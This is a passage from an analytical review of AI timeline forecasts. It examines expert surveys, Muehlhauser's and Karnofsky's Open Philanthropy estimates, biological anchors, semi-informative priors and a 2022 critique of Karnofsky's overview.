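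None of this explains why researchers put FAOL 56 to 104 years after HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The gap is unlikely to come from differences between the respondents, because the survey assigned the questions at random.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but offer several possibilities. The gap may be an effect of wording, respondents may not see the two milestones as closely connected, or other features of the questionnaire may have mattered. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so those who answered about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters. That could account for part of the gap, but respondents would have to think such disruption very likely for it to explain all 69 years.

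The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and then of an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, which can't come before the last occupation becomes automatable. People who answered the HLMI question, about "every task", had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks. If so, the HLMI date is too early because respondents overlooked the hardest tasks. Respondents may also have imagined employers replacing workers when they thought about jobs, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, which would make the FAOL date too late.

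Researchers also estimated in the survey how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected these rates forward without allowing for acceleration, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But it supports the HLMI estimate only modestly, because human-level performance in a single area of AI is easier than in every occupation.

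The gap was 56 years in 2024, smaller than in any earlier survey. According to Portfolio, the reason for the gap is still unclear to the organisers.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski argues that the two questions should produce one forecast. He pooled the answers to both and resampled the FAOL answers so that each question had equal weight. With median aggregation and his own curves, the pooled 2023 data give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

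| Version of the 2023 result | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.

He argues for pooling partly because the questions describe nearly the same event, and partly because people will remember only one number and publishing two lets them choose which. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported either date, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Readers of those six would learn that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that other researchers in the same survey, answering a similar question, said 2116.

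If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, the pooled date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. Even if they are the same event, researchers whose answers depend so much on wording may have no settled opinion to average. Adamczewski accepts that expert opinion could be described as undefined or unstable. He replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to separate those too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the two formats share one definition of the milestone and the HLMI and FAOL questions do not, so it is reasonable to pool across formats but not across definitions. The 2073 date also depends on weighting the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, which has the earlier forecasts, so counting every answer once would make the pooled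 date earlier.

The pooled 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 2110 for HLMI alone, even though adding the much later FAOL answers should push it back. The change from mean to median must be responsible. Adamczewski trusts this choice least, rating his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low", and he made it mainly because the median gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years. The span from 2048 to 2103 depends on this choice, and it makes the researchers look surer than the original HLMI curve does.

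He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a single year, along with the spread of opinion. The middle half of the pooled respondents put the chance of full automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and at 25% to 100% by 2103. At least a quarter of the curves were therefore at or near 100% by 2103, and another quarter were still at 25% or lower.

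## Open Philanthropy's first review, 2015 to 2016

In October 2015, before AI Impacts had run its own survey, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much attention to give the risks of advanced AI. To help, Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the evidence in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* and said which parts of it he believed. He did no literature search because he had followed the small field since 2011 and thought he already knew where to find most of the best recent work. AI Impacts had published much of that work, so his review largely re-examines material it had already covered.

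He revised the page three times in 2016 without changing his conclusion. In April he rewrote the part about computing power, and in May he added a section on past forecasts. In July he cut a phrase about experts and novices from his quotation of Grace, presumably because of the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison.

Muehlhauser wanted to date a milestone close to Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers most human professions but not every task. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Muehlhauser proposed a more precise test, in which a machine would have to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Because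 the cost limit was so high, a machine could pass long before employers would want to use it. Forecasters had rarely defined their milestones this precisely, so he couldn't tell how far their dates referred to the same event.

### The one survey he trusted

Muehlhauser objected to almost every survey on AI Impacts' list because either most participants weren't AI scientists, most were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the organisers had asked whoever attended a conference. He found only Müller and Bostrom's poll of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists free of all three problems.

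Müller and Bostrom took their list of 100 authors in May 2013 from Microsoft Academic Search, which ranked authors by citations. They replaced authors who had died, then e-mailed everyone on the list and sent up to two reminders. Twenty-nine people replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and let them choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

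| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

As in AI Impacts' surveys, a few very late answers can pull the mean far from the median. If 28 people had said 2050 and one had said 2650, the mean would be about 2071 and the standard deviation about 110 years. So the mean of 2072 may not reflect what most of the group thought.

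Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their averages. Across the four groups they polled, 7 of the 170 respondents answered "never" for the 50% date, too few to move the median much. For the 90% date, 28 did, and counting them would make the median later.

AI Impacts gives different dates for these 29 scientists. Its list of surveys and its *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* both give 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the medians for all 170 respondents, so its staff probably copied the wrong row. The incorrect 50% date makes the most-cited scientists appear to agree with the AGI conference participants. The correct date is 2050, so the scientists expected HLMI ten years later than the participants did, which lends some support to Walsh's suspicion that AGI enthusiasts had pulled the overall date forward.

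The poll's main weakness is that 71 people didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom pressed a random sample of 17 of them to answer, and the two who did gave earlier dates than the group's mean and median. Muehlhauser counted this as some evidence that optimists had not been more likely to reply, but two answers are too few to show much. Etzioni sent his 2016 poll to a similarly eminent group of 193 people. Walsh found the two polls' answers similar only if Etzioni's question about superintelligence is treated as equivalent to Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90% chance of HLMI.

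Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the poll every three to five years, perhaps with the 300 most-cited scientists. He also suggested a Delphi exercise with both AI scientists and people who had studied timelines for years, in which participants would see one another's answers and reasons and then revise their own.

### Computing power, missing abilities and disruptions

After the surveys, Muehlhauser considered forecasts based on trends. In a 2012 study of thousands of past technology forecasts, Mullins had found that those based on quantitative trends came true most often. Karnofsky later noted in a footnote that this advantage was not statistically significant once Mullins adjusted for the type of technology and the length of the forecast.

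The usual way to apply the idea to AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolate the price of computing to find when a machine with that capacity will become affordable. Muehlhauser listed results that AI Impacts had gathered. One method, associated with Hans Moravec, implied that such hardware already cost about $3 an hour. A second implied that an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055, and a third gave 2042 to 2087.

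He gave four reasons to discount these dates:

- Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude.
- Brains don't work much like today's computers.
- Good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and plentiful hardware for weak algorithms, so no fixed amount of computing power marks the point at which AI matches people.
- Most AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. Forecasters who added extra years for the difficulty of software seemed to be guessing.

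In the first version of the review, Muehlhauser (2015) listed the same weaknesses but still found it interesting that hardware trends agreed so closely with expert opinion. By April 2016 he gave the trends very little weight. The agreement was never strong evidence, because Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations were well known and may have influenced the experts.

Another approach is to list what AI can't yet do and estimate the shortest route to doing it. For example, someone might decide that HLMI needs long-term memory, hierarchical planning and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, and conclude that it is at least 20 years away. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone do this with much more than intuition, but this approach was still part of why he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years.

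He also listed events that could shift the date. It could come later if computer chips stopped improving at their usual pace, researchers ran out of easy discoveries, society collapsed, or people chose to hold AI back for safety reasons. It could come sooner if neuroscientists worked out the brain's algorithms or if quantum computing helped. He gave none of these events a probability.

One of the disruptions he had listed in 2013 was that AI might become valuable enough for small improvements to attract large investments. By 2015 this seemed to have begun, and he could quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

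### Forecasts that keep their distance

In Grace's combined chart of surveys and individual predictions, Muehlhauser noticed that the median forecast seemed to move about one year later with each calendar year, so HLMI always stayed 10 to 50 years away.

Muehlhauser thought 10 to 50 years might be what people say when they have no idea when AI will arrive. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer for a technology with no clear path to it, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless the forecaster has a particular obstacle in mind. If he was right, a typical forecast made in 1990 might have been for 2015 and one made in 2010 for 2035, and neither would contain much information about AI. The surveys' dates would then cluster between 2040 and 2050 partly because of when the surveys took place. Muehlhauser judged the pattern by eye, without calculating it. He suggested checking whether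 old forecasts of spaceflight, self-driving cars and other technologies followed the same pattern.

The individual predictions in the chart also came from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser (2016) found that 46 of the 65 statements in AI Impacts' cleaned dataset, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 came from Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but it should be 19.

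This may be because of how MIRI's contractors found the predictions. MIRI created LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been active on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers who knew the machine learning community better would have found a rather different set. AI Impacts also lists Kruel's interviews as a survey, so the surveys and the individual statements overlap.

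### What early hype shows

People often argue that forecasters should discount what AI researchers say now because AI researchers have been wrong before. For his companion study, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many of the predictions in them to their original sources. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time.

He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978, and by 1970 had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

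Muehlhauser thought some of the best-known examples were exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing."

His other example is less convincing. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Muehlhauser doubted that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon also predicted in that passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But Simon was separating what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do. Simon's machines might well have counted as HLMI under Muehlhauser's own test, which allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker.

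After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The dataset has only three predictions made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow task. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much.

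Muehlhauser also looked for early critics whom a careful reader could have believed. He was impressed by a 1965 report in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time, and by the cautious remarks of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study in that period he might well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon. He admitted that hindsight makes this guess unreliable.

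The study weakens the argument from past failure, since it found one period of serious overoptimism about human-level AI, not a repeated cycle. It is less useful for judging how accurate forecasters are, because so few of them published dates after 1973. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, also found it hard to learn much from long-range forecasts more generally, because they were often too vague to check.

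### "Very little" and "at least 10%"

Muehlhauser's answer to the question in his title was "Very little." He thought surveys and hardware trends only weakly suggested that HLMI would arrive during the 21st century. His own 70% interval was 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135. He called it unstable, meaning that if he forgot it and someone asked again, he might as easily say 15 to 90 years or 10 to 150.

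He had noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of the argument, their overall estimate rarely moved, and he suspected the same of himself. His review fits this pattern, since he sharply downgraded the hardware trends in April 2016 and added a study of past forecasts in May without changing the interval.

In May 2016 Karnofsky drew on the review to make a more definite claim, that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support an estimate of at least 1%.

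These two positions are compatible. Muehlhauser's 70% interval left 30% outside it, and he didn't say how much of that came before the ten-year mark. If half did, and he spread the 70% evenly over the interval's 110 years, the chance of HLMI within 20 years would be about 21% (15% plus 6%). If none did, the chance would be about 6%, or higher if he gave more weight to the earlier decades. Karnofsky's milestone, TAI, was also easier to reach than HLMI. 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016) had already read the interval as putting significant probability on the next 20 years, and treated the uncertainty itself as a reason to worry.

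Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also used some of the same evidence differently. Muehlhauser listed the growth in investment as a possible disruption. Karnofsky quoted the same remark by Russell as a reason to think survey respondents had set their dates too late, since they might be projecting past progress forward. He noted that the most-cited scientists' 10% dates, 2024 by the median and 2034 by the mean, fell within his 20-year period. He had strong reservations about all the surveys, but said he would have thought quite differently if their 10% dates had been much later.

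Karnofsky's main evidence came from months of discussion with three friends, not from Muehlhauser's review. The friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were early-career AI researchers. With three other researchers, they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that any of the problems needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. Taken together, the researchers' estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

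Karnofsky responded to the objection that people who know very little have no more reason to say 10% than 1%. He replied that his figure did not come from ignorance alone, because the investigation could have found a longer list of problems or more pessimistic researchers. He gave a probability of 5% or less to some other developments that might look about as likely without investigation, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

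This is a reasonable defence of forming the view, but outsiders had little way to check it. The six researchers had not published their list, the conversations were private, and Karnofsky conceded that his friends weren't a representative sample. He said he didn't expect the post to be highly convincing to readers without the same access. Five years later, in Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he still gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

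## Open Philanthropy's 2021 overview of arguments and expert opinion

In 2016 Karnofsky had little evidence to show readers who doubted his 10% estimate. Over the next five years Open Philanthropy's staff wrote long reports on many of the questions behind it. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, posted in September 2021, sums up these reports and a few other sources in one table. He estimated a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

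By this time he had a particular form of TAI in mind, AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). It is close to the first item on his 2016 list, AI that does everything human scientists do.

### What the table contains

Karnofsky expected many readers to find TAI this century too wild to accept without exceptionally good arguments. He therefore included two rows that forecast a date and four on what he called the burden of proof, meaning how good such a forecast needs to be.

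| Line of argument | Purpose | What Karnofsky took from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey | Forecast | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100 |
| Biological anchors | Forecast | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100 |
| Few centuries can be the most important one | Burden of proof | This century looks special even before anyone considers AI |
| Semi-informative priors | Burden of proof | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 |
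| Economic growth | Burden of proof | Long-run trends point to explosive growth by 2043–2065 |
| Past AI forecasts | Burden of proof | Hype peaked in 1956–1973, and people often exaggerate it |
| Karnofsky's overall judgement | Headline | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100 |

The survey figures are for high-level machine intelligence, and Karnofsky mentioned that respondents gave much later dates when the question was slightly different. The other rows with percentages are for milestones he thought were at least as demanding as PASTA, so those percentages should, if anything, be too low for PASTA.

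### Biological anchors

The forecast that Cotra's model gives for year t is

P(TAI by t) = P(required computation ≤ affordable computation in t)

To estimate the required computation, she started from the brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate was that 10^15 operations per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at that rate a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations. Her highest estimate was about 10^41 operations, for the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution.

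The estimates between these are for training a neural network about as large as a brain, based on how much computation it usually takes to train a network of a given size. A network that has to finish a long task before it can learn whether it succeeded uses far more computation on each attempt, so Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks. She weighted each anchor and combined them into one probability distribution for the computation required.

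Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took figures from a draft of Cotra's report that can be used to estimate how much computation developers could afford. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost about $4.6 million, or roughly 6.5 × 10^16 operations per dollar. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 6.5 × 10^27 operations, and $100 billion, the high end of Cotra's tentative forecast, would buy about 6.5 × 10^29.

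Better algorithms also reduce the computation a task requires. OpenAI found that algorithmic progress had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Even if the requirement for TAI fell much more slowly, halving every three years, a $100 billion run in 2036 would be equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is millions of times the figure for a human lifetime and billions of times less than the figure for evolution, so the forecast for 2036 depends mostly on how much weight the neural network anchors get.

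Cotra's best guess was 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her spreadsheet gives 2053 for the median, which probably explains why Karnofsky wrote 2055 and she wrote 2050. She also gave a range for views that she thought were defensible, which Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a critique from 2022, set beside her best guess:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
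|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Karnofsky's table leaves out this range. He discussed the model's weaknesses two months later in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). Cotra had calculated as if developers would build TAI in one enormous run of trial and error, and he thought they almost certainly wouldn't. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data and gradually become broader. Computation is also probably not the only obstacle, since developers might struggle to find training data or to set up tasks that a system can attempt millions of times. These problems could delay TAI well beyond Cotra's dates, but a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner.

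### Semi-informative priors

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly report of how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

Under Davidson's rule, if the chance of success on the first trial is 1 in k, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m / (k + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more to come, it gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of AGI within ten years, so Davidson rejected it.

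Moving k from 300 to 100 raises the chance by 2036 from about 4% to 8.9%, and moving it to 1,000 lowers the chance to 1.5%. The starting chance therefore matters a great deal, and Davidson tried to narrow it by looking at comparable cases:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. After a rough correction for having listed only successes, he took this to suggest 1 in 300.
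- Notable conjectures in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He had the best data for these but thought they resembled AGI least.
- Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he put the upper limit at about 1 in 130.
- Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies now. He expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive in a decade, which puts the limit for each at about 1 in 100 or lower.

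Davidson settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He called all these arguments fairly weak and said someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial is a calendar year, the central estimate for 2036 is 4%. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of years researchers had worked on AI as a trial. Judging by the growth in published papers, this total was rising by about 11% a year, which makes about ten trials a year, compared with about four at 4.3%, the growth rate of American research as a whole. More trials a year also means more past failures, so the estimate for 2036 only doubles, to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial instead brings the estimate to about 15%.

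He gave these three versions a starting weight of 30% each and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely before 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Karnofsky's 13% for 2060 comes from the same distribution. Davidson set the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

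Davidson's most useful result concerns the common objection that people have tried to build AGI for decades and failed. With calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 5% only if k is above about 240. Anyone with an estimate that low must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries, and the 64 years of failure since then add little to that view. Starting the count much earlier also changes the estimate less than one might expect. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, but ancient years count for less because technology advanced so slowly, Davidson's estimates of the chance by 2036 stay between about 1% and 7%.

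### Unusual centuries, growth and hype

The other burden-of-proof rows don't forecast when AI will arrive. In a post on these rows, Karnofsky started from his two-thirds chance of TAI by 2100. He gave at least an even chance that people would then stop being the main force in world events and, if they did, at least an even chance that a stable civilisation would spread across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about one third for the first outcome and one sixth for both, close to the 15–30% chance he gave to this being the most important century.

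One objection is that a randomly chosen century is very unlikely to be the most important. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky answered that for most of the past the human population was tiny and had almost no technology. He also thought that a galaxy-wide civilisation could well begin within the next 100,000 years, which would again give each of those centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that this was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate. To explain the difference, he pointed to the speed of recent economic and scientific change and to how recently AI research began, but he didn't quantify how much these raise the estimate.

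The growth argument has a similar purpose. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and PASTA might raise that to 100% or more. Such a jump looks less strange beside the longer record, in which growth mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy report, extrapolates that acceleration and projects that growth will become explosive (more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warned against putting much weight on this projection. Davidson, in an earlier report, found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. The row on past forecasts comes from Muehlhauser's study of early AI predictions, from which Karnofsky concluded that past hype was a poor reason to dismiss careful estimates.

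### From the table to the headline

Karnofsky gave no weights or formula for turning the table into his headline figures. His "more than 10%" for 2036 is compatible with both the survey and biological anchors. His 2060 figure matches the survey's and is slightly below that of biological anchors, and his 2100 figure is a little below both. The semi-informative priors figures are far lower, at 13% for 2060 and 20% for 2100. A simple average of the three sets of numbers would be about 39% for 2060 and 57% for 2100, well below his figures.

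A weighted average can come close to Karnofsky's numbers. If semi-informative priors get a weight of 15% and the other two share the rest equally, the result is about 17% by 2036, 46% by 2060 and 67% by 2100, taking biological anchors as about 53% for 2060. But Karnofsky did not arrive at his numbers this way. In the post on bounding, he explained that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, because by then developers could afford the largest training runs anyone could plausibly need and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into 60–65%, but here he lowered it to 50% to allow for the burden of proof.

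He also said which other estimates he could understand:

| Date | His estimate | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third to 90% |

These ranges are more informative than the headline because he would not have called a 25% chance of TAI by 2060 unreasonable, even though someone with that view would have a median several decades later than his.

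Whether Karnofsky allowed enough for the burden of proof depends on how one uses Davidson's numbers. Davidson offered them as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and Karnofsky wrote that they were lower than his own but "not much lower". That is true for 2036, where moving from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% takes very little evidence. But moving from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes evidence that is nearly seven times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and moving from 20% to two thirds for 2100 takes evidence eight times as likely. Detailed evidence about computing might be that strong, but Karnofsky was relying on a model he had just said leaves out important obstacles.

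Karnofsky emailed a shorter version of the case to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky wrote that biological anchors point to TAI this century however one runs the analysis, and that surveys and Metaculus forecasts support the same conclusion. He described semi-informative priors as a rebuttal to the idea of a "giant burden of proof" and said that specific arguments for dates after 2100 were close to nonexistent. But Davidson's central estimate in the semi-informative priors report gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. A reader who thinks detailed forecasts of distant technology are nearly worthless has reason to stay close to that estimate, even without a specific argument for a late date.

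Other readers thought Karnofsky was too cautious. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected TAI much sooner, replied to the November post that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky had written that TAI by 2036 required several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo thought this applied better to a forecast of no TAI by then, because developers had several routes to dangerous abilities and all of them would have to fail. Karnofsky replied that there had been several possible routes in 1970 and 1990 too. He added that GPT-3 had been available for more than a year and was within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's size, but nobody seemed to have got it to do economically useful work in anything like the way a person does. Kokotajlo said that in 2006 there had been only one route, an unprecedented breakthrough, but admitted that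 he might have been just as excited then.

### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky wrote that his numbers contradicted no expert consensus, but that they lacked the kind of expert support that climate science has because no field of experts had studied the question. Forecasting transformative AI draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and he thought it was more like building an election forecast than like academic political science. He didn't want to leave it to AI researchers, who seemed not to have thought hard about it, and he compared asking them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

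Open Philanthropy had asked outsiders to review the main reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's, economists reviewed Davidson's on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed his semi-informative priors. Carlsmith's report on the brain involved more than 20 conversations with experts but had no published reviews. Nobody reviewed Muehlhauser's study or *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, although much of the latter's analysis is also in the report on explosive growth. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but Karnofsky judged that none had shown that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

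Cotra's seven reviewers were qualified, but some were close to the subject. These included a researcher on DeepMind's AGI safety team, a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute, and an independent researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and one anonymous reviewer were also among the seven. People who already think the question is important are more likely to agree to read a very long report about it, and may also be more likely to accept its premises.

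Karnofsky described a sceptic who says that the claim is too wild, that people who believe they live at the most important time in history are usually deluding themselves, and that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular". She doesn't trust herself to judge the arguments, so she decides to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached agreement. Karnofsky sympathised with everything except the decision to wait.

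Karnofsky thought that waiting for a field of experts to form could take too long. He compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was already a case for expecting something big, but it didn't fit what institutions were used to handling. He also imagined a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science did not exist, and argued that it would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to form before cutting emissions.

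He also thought that taking the claim seriously was the best way to find out whether it was wrong. In the early years he and his colleagues had discussed their ideas with AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague to refute, so they wrote the reports partly to give critics something definite to criticize. If the critics who could refute the argument were ignoring it because it sounded silly, it would have to become better known before they responded.

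Finally, he argued that people who make a habit of insisting on a robust consensus will never be among the first to act on something important. He was willing to risk some self-delusion to avoid that, provided people first investigate as far as is practical and look especially for biases towards their own importance.

The argument about time depends on the forecast. If TAI is very unlikely before 2100, there is time to build a field first, so the comparison with a pandemic will persuade mainly people who already find the probabilities credible. The last argument would also excuse acting on many other alarming claims, most of which are false, and it relies mainly on the condition about investigating to separate the true claims from the false ones. The case for inviting criticism is stronger because it holds whether or not the forecast is right. It also supports publishing and discussing the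 claim, which costs much less than reorganising a foundation's spending around it.

### The 2022 red-team exercise

The next year, a training organisation called Training for Good ran a challenge in which participants "red-teamed" influential work, or deliberately looked for weaknesses in it. Simon and Vasco chose Karnofsky's overview and checked whether he had read his sources correctly, whether his forecast followed from them and whether the sources were representative.

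They examined the three sources with numerical forecasts for TAI or something close to it: the 2016 survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors. Their readings matched his to one significant figure. They then fitted two families of smooth curves, lognormal and loguniform, to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100. They also combined the three sources in two ways, giving more weight to those whose curves were less spread out. This gave biological anchors 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and semi-informative priors 5%.

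| | 2036 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Survey, lognormal | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Biological anchors, lognormal | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors, lognormal | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Weighted average of the lognormal curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| All fitted curves, lowest to highest | 8–25% | 11–42% | 18–80% |

Every curve they fitted gives a probability below 50% for 2060, but they still judged Karnofsky's forecast reasonable. The shortfall is mostly due to the fitting, which used only the figures for 2036 and 2100, so the curves don't match the sources' own figures for the years in between. For example, the survey's own figure for 2060 is about 49%, but the fitted curve gives 41%.

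The weights are harder to defend. Weighting by spread gives the most weight to the most confident forecast, and Davidson's distribution is wide because he deliberately left out most of the evidence. The calculation therefore shows that Karnofsky's figures are compatible with his two forecast rows, but not how much the burden-of-proof rows should count. Simon and Vasco described the calculation mainly as a sanity check.

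They recommended that he define TAI more precisely and say how much weight he gave each source. His explanation of "mild surprise" had partly met the second request, but only in words. They also wondered whether he had missed Chinese research because of the language barrier, and why he didn't think it was a major problem that his sources estimated dates for something harder to achieve than PASTA. If PASTA could come much earlier than the milestones in the reports, his dates would be too late.

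They also considered whether publishing early dates might make developers race, but thought Karnofsky's dates would, if anything, have the opposite effect, because his median was later than the Metaculus median.

Simon and Vasco had asked about reviews of Muehlhauser's study, so Karnofsky revised an earlier draft to add a footnote saying that the study had none. They also name 12 people as reviewers of Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, but Davidson thanks only four for reviewing the full report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Most of the others are economists and probably reviewed his report on growth instead.

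In the comments, a reader named Peter pointed out that Simon and Vasco had swapped Cotra's conservative and aggressive medians, which they corrected. He also warned against treating her range as a confidence interval, since she hadn't calculated it as one. Simon and Vasco's exercise was a useful check on the overview's arithmetic. Karnofsky had hoped to provoke a search for a fatal flaw, but they did not examine the content of the expert reviews or test the assumptions in the reports.

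### The inputs after 2021

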